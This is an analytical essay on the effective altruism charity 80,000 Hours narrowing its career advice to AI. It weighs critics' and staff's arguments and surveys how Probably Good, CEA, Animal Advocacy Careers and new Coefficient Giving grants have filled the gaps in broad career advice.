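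The podcast is the easiest place to look for narrowing. A commenter, JWS, asked for more guests who could make a serious case against the charity's view of AGI, suggesting nine, including AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. Without such guests, JWS wrote, outsiders might see the shift as "surprising and suspicious convergence" instead of a response to evidence. JWS also argued that interviewing people who already agreed would not persuade anyone who distrusted the AI safety community. The survey gives JWS some support, since respondents who deferred more to mainstream experts tended to rate AI risks lower.

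The show has aired some scepticism since then, but mostly from insiders. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' late-2025 podcast update praised an episode with Toby Ord, a philosopher at the centre of EA who doubted that companies could keep improving AI by spending more on computing. The commenter also asked for Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. None of JWS's nine appeared among the five guests named in the update or in the interviews that Wiblin's July 2026 episode recommended. The notes to Wiblin's January episode referred listeners to a different podcast for Sutton and for two researchers who expected AGI to take 30 years.

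Still, Wiblin relied on Ord's criticism in January to explain why progress might slow. Six months later he took back part of the argument, after researchers at Redwood Research found that AI's cost on one set of tasks had stayed at about 3% of a person's. This was a healthy public exchange. Guests who doubt that AI will advance quickly would have less to offer now than in March 2025, because events since then have contradicted many of them. A guest who expects fast progress but little danger would test the charity's position better.

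### Losing sight of the good

Mjreard's essay *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* describes a wider version of this problem through a lightly fictionalised retreat for about 25 people, run by a former EA group that had dropped the name. Three or four attendees were vegetarian or vegan, while Mjreard would once have expected about 70%. A talk on giving away part of one's income got polite nods and a few offended looks, and almost everything else was about AI. Mjreard saw 80,000 Hours as the clearest example of the trend because it had once compared causes for its readers and was now in effect telling them that the comparison was over.

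Mjreard feared that AI safety would stop being a means to a better world and become the goal. An organisation could play down extinction to attract talented people and respectable allies, planning to return to it once it has more influence. By then it would have hired many people who never shared the original aim. Mjreard had met graduates of an AI safety course who seemed not to know that anyone worried about human extinction. One reply to Mjreard's essay added that the staff who care most may notice the drift and leave, which would speed it up.

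Koehler shared several of these worries but thought Mjreard had misread the shift. Koehler argued that every organisation has to aim at something more specific than "the good", and that 80,000 Hours had replaced one such target, career changes in general, with another. It still had to compare options within AI safety, because the label covers work of very different value. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing AI-enabled coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment to see where an extra talented person would help most. The website team also wanted readers to pick up EA habits of thought along with an interest in AI, because otherwise they might take any job with "AI safety" in the title. The team accepted that this would make the site more complicated and lose some visitors.

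Koehler's reply is convincing about choices within AI, but it applies less to the choice between AI and other causes. Koehler wanted to see more research comparing causes, but a charity that does little or no new research outside AI will mostly learn new things about AI. If someone found an unusually good way to prevent pandemics or help farmed animals, the charity's staff would be less likely to notice.

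### What would change the charity's mind?

Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI levelled off at something impressive but not transformative. Koehler said it might suffer, but she thought slow progress would be better for the world, and she would still be glad to have told readers what staff believed. SiebeRozendal suspected that worry about reputation had quietly held EA back from AI for years, and wondered why people rarely considered that the charity would gain credibility for its early warning if AI did turn out to be the biggest issue.

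AI has not levelled off, so the danger Harnes described has receded for now. The benefit of being early has been more mixed than SiebeRozendal hoped, because much of the attention it brought is hostile. Olvera wrote in October 2026 that the Trump administration and the media were singling out EA and AI safety for criticism, and that the public now knew the movement mainly for predicting that AI would kill everyone.

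A commenter called untanglerfish proposed that, as a safeguard for members who cared about other causes, 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broad focus if, for example, yearly investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. Bowerman had already said in the announcement that staff planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. An anonymous commenter asked when staff would do this, whether the charity would publish the signs, and how likely it was that the decision was a mistake. By mid-April 2025, nobody had answered in the thread.

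80,000 Hours does not appear to have published such a list since. Its half-year update for late 2025 does not include one, and its current strategy statement contains only a general promise to change course if staff change their minds about AI.

The promise untanglerfish wanted would not have required the charity to change course so far. Wiblin put spending on AI data centres and equipment at about $600 billion for 2026, and models have beaten most of the benchmarks anyone might have chosen. But those tests only cover the possibility that AI slows down, and few of the critics based their case on that. A more useful list would include signs that AI safety employers can fill their jobs without the charity's help, or that its narrower audience produces fewer people to work on AI than the old one did.

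## Did 80,000 Hours owe the movement broad advice, and who could replace it?

Even if 80,000 Hours was right about AI, it may have owed something to the people who relied on its broader advice. The mildest complaint of this kind was about the lack of notice. A young forum user, who had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with the charity's help, wrote that it had neither warned nor consulted the community. The user did not object to the new focus itself. But some warning would have given Probably Good, a smaller charity that advises on careers in many causes, time to prepare, and helped student groups decide where to send people next.

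One reply was that consultation would have taken a lot of effort, and that organisations' freedom to make their own decisions was a strength of EA. The commenter Jason accepted the charity's right to change but would have liked more notice. Staff had been discussing the move for more than a year, so they could probably have given some.

Ben Plaut, the AI safety researcher, raised a larger objection in the comments under Bowerman's announcement. He argued that 80,000 Hours had so much influence that its decision would probably change who joined EA, yet it had based that decision only on its staff's beliefs, though he wasn't asking for a vote. He distinguished between helping people do the most good according to their own views and according to the adviser's, and thought the second approach could damage a community even when the adviser was right. He asked staff which approach they were aiming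 for, and got no answer in the thread.

Manuel Allgaier thought that 80,000 Hours, like any EA organisation, should do whatever it expected to have the most impact overall, even if something else would be better for the EA community. Anyone who shares EA's aims will find this hard to dispute, since the community exists to help other people. But Plaut's worry still applies, because a weaker community will do less good in future, and a charity that follows Allgaier's rule has to count that loss.

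### Is careers advice a natural monopoly?

Jason argued that an organisation has a stronger duty to serve people who disagree with it when its service is a natural monopoly, or close to one, meaning that a second provider would mostly split the users and leave everyone worse off. Jason's examples were the EA Forum and university groups. Careers advice is different, because several charities can offer it, and some already did. If there were advisers, advisees and funders interested in other causes, Jason saw no clear reason why someone else would not fill the gap. Jason did expect 80,000 Hours to mention the alternatives to people who wanted to work on something else.

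The test works well for advising calls. Each adviser can take only so many, so a small charity can offer them about as efficiently as a large one. It works less well for websites, because a well-known site keeps attracting readers at almost no extra cost. This strengthens the case for 80,000 Hours sending readers on to other organisations, though it doesn't oblige 80,000 Hours to keep writing about every cause.

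### Which gap could someone else fill sooner?

Jakob Lohmar argued against the shift. He said that at least one EA organisation should give careers advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours should be the one to do it because it had the experience and reputation.

Jason answered with a parallel argument that at least one EA organisation should give excellent advice on AI careers now, and that 80,000 Hours should focus on AI because it could do this sooner than anyone else. If both arguments are accepted, the choice depends on which service's absence would do more harm over the next one to three years, and which one another organisation could supply sooner. Suppose another organisation could build a good multi-cause service in one year but would need three to build a good AI service. If the two matter equally, 80,000 Hours should take the AI work, because that leaves a gap of one year instead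 of three. Lohmar thought the comparison probably favoured broad advice, because the charity's history and brand suited it better to that work.

Some evidence comes from the Career Advising Meta Forum, a working group that careers organisations started in late spring 2025. It collected rough estimates of how many people each organisation advised in a year. The larger ones were:

| Organisation | Who it mainly serves | People advised a year |
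|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | People interested in AI and other top problems | 1,400–1,600 |
| Probably Good | Students and early- to mid-career professionals, across causes | About 500 |
| Consultants for Impact | Current and former business consultants | 350–400 |
| Successif | Experienced professionals moving into AI safety | 300–400 |
| Magnify Mentoring | People from under-represented groups, across causes | About 300 |
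| Animal Advocacy Careers | People who want to help farmed animals | 275–300 |

Organisations other than 80,000 Hours and Successif, including the smaller groups, advised roughly 2,500 people a year. Some people will have used more than one of them, and many of the services are only for people in one profession, country or religion. But there was already more multi-cause advice than the reaction on the forum suggested, and less specialist AI advice outside 80,000 Hours. This supports Jason's position on calls.

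The charity's audience is harder to judge. Most people in it had come for general advice about doing good, which supports Lohmar's argument. But the success of the charity's AI videos suggests that its skill at reaching people didn't depend on the old subject.

### A separate organisation or a separate name

Rockwell and Håkon Harnes wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its name for broad advice and launch its AI work under another name. Rebecca Herbst suggested the reverse, that 80,000 Hours spin out its non-AI work if another organisation was interested in it.

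Arden Koehler replied that staff were still considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but leaned weakly towards changing the existing one. A new site would need time to build an audience, and they thought the matter was urgent. They were not considering a new organisation. Koehler's main reason was that a cause-impartial charity should tell its existing audience which problems it thinks are most pressing. Cody Fenwick told Herbst that staff had also considered a spin-out, but no part of the charity worked separately on other causes, so there was nothing to split off.

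Fenwick's answer is about the staff, but Rockwell mostly wanted to save the charity's name and reach, which it could partly share without splitting its team. The commenter Forumite suggested that other groups could record episodes for the podcast's feed and 80,000 Hours could reject any that weren't good enough. Luisa Rodriguez replied but didn't take up the idea. Another commenter, Ula Zarosa, wondered whether the charity might share its code and articles with CEA. 80,000 Hours has since done something like this with its job listings.

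David Reinstein thought a clear AI brand would leave more room for other organisations. If 80,000 Hours still looked like a general careers service, people might assume it already covered careers in global health. Romain Barbe instead advised keeping the broad branding, and 80,000 Hours has mostly done so. Reinstein's worry has not come true among funders, at least. Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) says the shift has made Probably Good more valuable to young people interested in global health and animal welfare. A student who finds 80,000 Hours through a search engine is less likely to know this.

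### Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers

Probably Good comes closest to replacing 80,000 Hours, and it was preparing to expand before 80,000 Hours changed direction. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient Giving's) *Probably Good general support 2024* (2024) describes a two-year grant of $2 million. By late March 2025 Probably Good had announced that it was restarting one-to-one advising, and its *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* invited people at any career stage, including those still exploring what an impactful career might look like. By November it had roughly doubled its capacity, according to its *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025).

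Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) gives the fullest account of the organisation's results, covering about a year and a half. By the end of that period, it had hired two advisers, held more than 500 calls and helped at least 85 people move into impactful careers. That is 17 times as many people as in its previous evaluation period, which implies an earlier figure of about five. It also tried headhunting and group workshops, then paused both so that its advisers could concentrate on calls.

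A reader asked Probably Good how it knew it had caused these career changes. It replied that it asks people how likely they were to have made the change anyway, and that its methods were still a work in progress. The 85 may therefore include some people who would have changed careers without its help.

Probably Good has held 500 advising calls since the restart, or a little over 110 a quarter. That is more than a third of the roughly 300 that 80,000 Hours, with four advisers, planned for the first quarter of 2026. The audience gap is larger, with about 13,000 newsletter subscribers against 80,000 Hours' 560,000. Money is part of the reason. 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* (2025) include a marketing budget of $2.83 million for 2025 alone, more than Open Philanthropy's whole two-year grant to Probably Good.

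Animal Advocacy Careers serves people who have already decided to work on helping animals, so it can replace only part of 80,000 Hours' old service. It reported that it filled 105 roles in its first five years and spent $950,000, or about $9,000 a role. In 2024 it held more than 100 coaching sessions and helped 26 people into new jobs, and it hired another adviser to help it reach 240 sessions in 2025. For someone who wants to work against factory farming, it may well be better than the old service, because its advisers know the employers and work only on careers in this field.

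### The Centre for Effective Altruism

CEA seemed the obvious organization to offer broad advice because its "principles-first" policy is to promote EA's methods without promoting any single cause. Zarosa asked CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, whether it could quickly set up a multi-cause job board, careers articles and an advising service. Robinson wanted all of these to exist but didn't think CEA should run them for now. It had other priorities, and it lacked the staff and infrastructure for careers articles and advising. Robinson hoped that Probably Good would take on much of the work, and suggested that the EA Opportunities Board, a small listings page CEA had recently taken over, might list more jobs.

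Eight days after 80,000 Hours' announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Stewardship* strategy confirmed the principles-first policy and made no move into general careers advice. CEA instead put its effort into events, groups, communications and fundraising. It was not short of money by the standards of this field. It spent $21.8 million in 2025, about twice 80,000 Hours' budget, and grew from 42 to 66 staff, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*.

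Even so, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has done more than Robinson offered. In 2025 it launched a four-day online bootcamp for people who want to change careers. *Career Bootcamp Lead*, a CEA job advert from summer 2026, reports 137 graduates in the first year and 1,818 applications to the latest round. Some graduates went to work on AI policy, and others on biosecurity or farmed animals. CEA wants to more than double the number of graduates in 2026. But the course is for accomplished professionals, so it does little for undecided students.

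It also developed the job board. In March 2025, Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours had said that, roughly, 80,000 Hours' board covered existential risk, Probably Good's leaned towards global health and Animal Advocacy Careers' covered animals. Barnes thought people might do more good with their time than by building a fourth board to cover every cause. Allgaier thought combining the three might be fairly easy, but worthwhile only if enough people used the result.

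CEA has now built something close to this. Hasselblad (2026), in *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, says the board began listing full-time jobs that April, with help from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. It carries most of 80,000 Hours' full-time listings and most of those Probably Good highlights. Monthly visitors had risen from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to 7,900, and 48% of visitors were not using the other popular boards, which suggests unmet demand. It is less clear how many visitors get jobs, which another job advert, CEA's *Product Lead, Opportunities Board*, lists as one of two big open questions. The other is whether the board can attract enough traffic.

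AI is also prominent on the *Opportunities board* run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where a snapshot shows 163 listings for AI safety and policy, 101 for global health, 50 for biosecurity and 49 for animal welfare. In the comments on Hasselblad's post, Probably Good recommended its own board to people who wanted the widest choice, CEA's to those who wanted traditional EA jobs and 80,000 Hours' to those set on AI. Barnes broadly agreed. A student organiser in Cambridge said that recommending several boards made one-to-one conversations more awkward.

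### New money and new organisations

Jason's prediction depended on funders, and one funder has done much to fulfil it. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) announced that its programme for effective giving and careers had nearly three times as much money for 2026 as in earlier years. Coefficient Giving then invited applications from careers organisations, expecting to award about $5 million. It estimated a one-in-four chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and received 474. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that it awarded about $13 million to 28 organisations, a total larger than 80,000 Hours' entire 2025 budget. Thirteen of the grants support work across causes, and global health is the most common focus among the rest.

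Most of this money does not pay for the kind of advice 80,000 Hours used to give. The largest share went to fellowships and job placements, including a vaccine training programme and a World Bank fellowship for government analysts. These might do more for global health than advising calls because they put people directly into jobs, but applicants have to know already that they want to work in global health.

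At least one of the grantees, Pivot to Good, is new. It helps senior people leave corporate jobs. But Coefficient Giving does not link any of the grants to the shift at 80,000 Hours, and the main replacements for 80,000 Hours' broad advice all existed before March 2025. Those replacements also depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, so a change in its priorities could undo much of the progress.

### The gaps that remain

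Undecided students have gained less than people in mid-career. Coefficient Giving aimed its 2026 funding round at experienced professionals and people in poorer countries, reasoning that much of the existing support was for students. That was a fair description while 80,000 Hours was advising students with a wide range of interests, but under 80,000 Hours' new, higher bar, many of those students now have only Probably Good's few advisers and whatever their local group can offer. Allgaier had also suggested a service to help school leavers decide what to study, but was unlikely to start one soon.

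No one has clearly replaced 80,000 Hours' research either. It used to investigate which careers did the most good in many fields, and other advisers borrowed from its work. Probably Good has overhauled its main articles, but since late 2025 its content team has concentrated on the newsletter. Coefficient Giving has deliberately given low priority to research comparing causes, because the benefits are hard to evaluate and the work would have to meet a very high standard. If nobody pays for this research, advisers will keep recommending whatever looked best in about 2024.

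Bowerman had named biosecurity and nuclear security as fields where someone might start a new advice service. Biosecurity is better served, since High Impact Medicine advises doctors and medical students who want to work on it and 80,000 Hours still covers much of it. None of the organisations in the Career Advising Meta Forum's list specialises in nuclear security, although people can still find vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board, which Barnes said would continue to treat nuclear work as relevant to AI.
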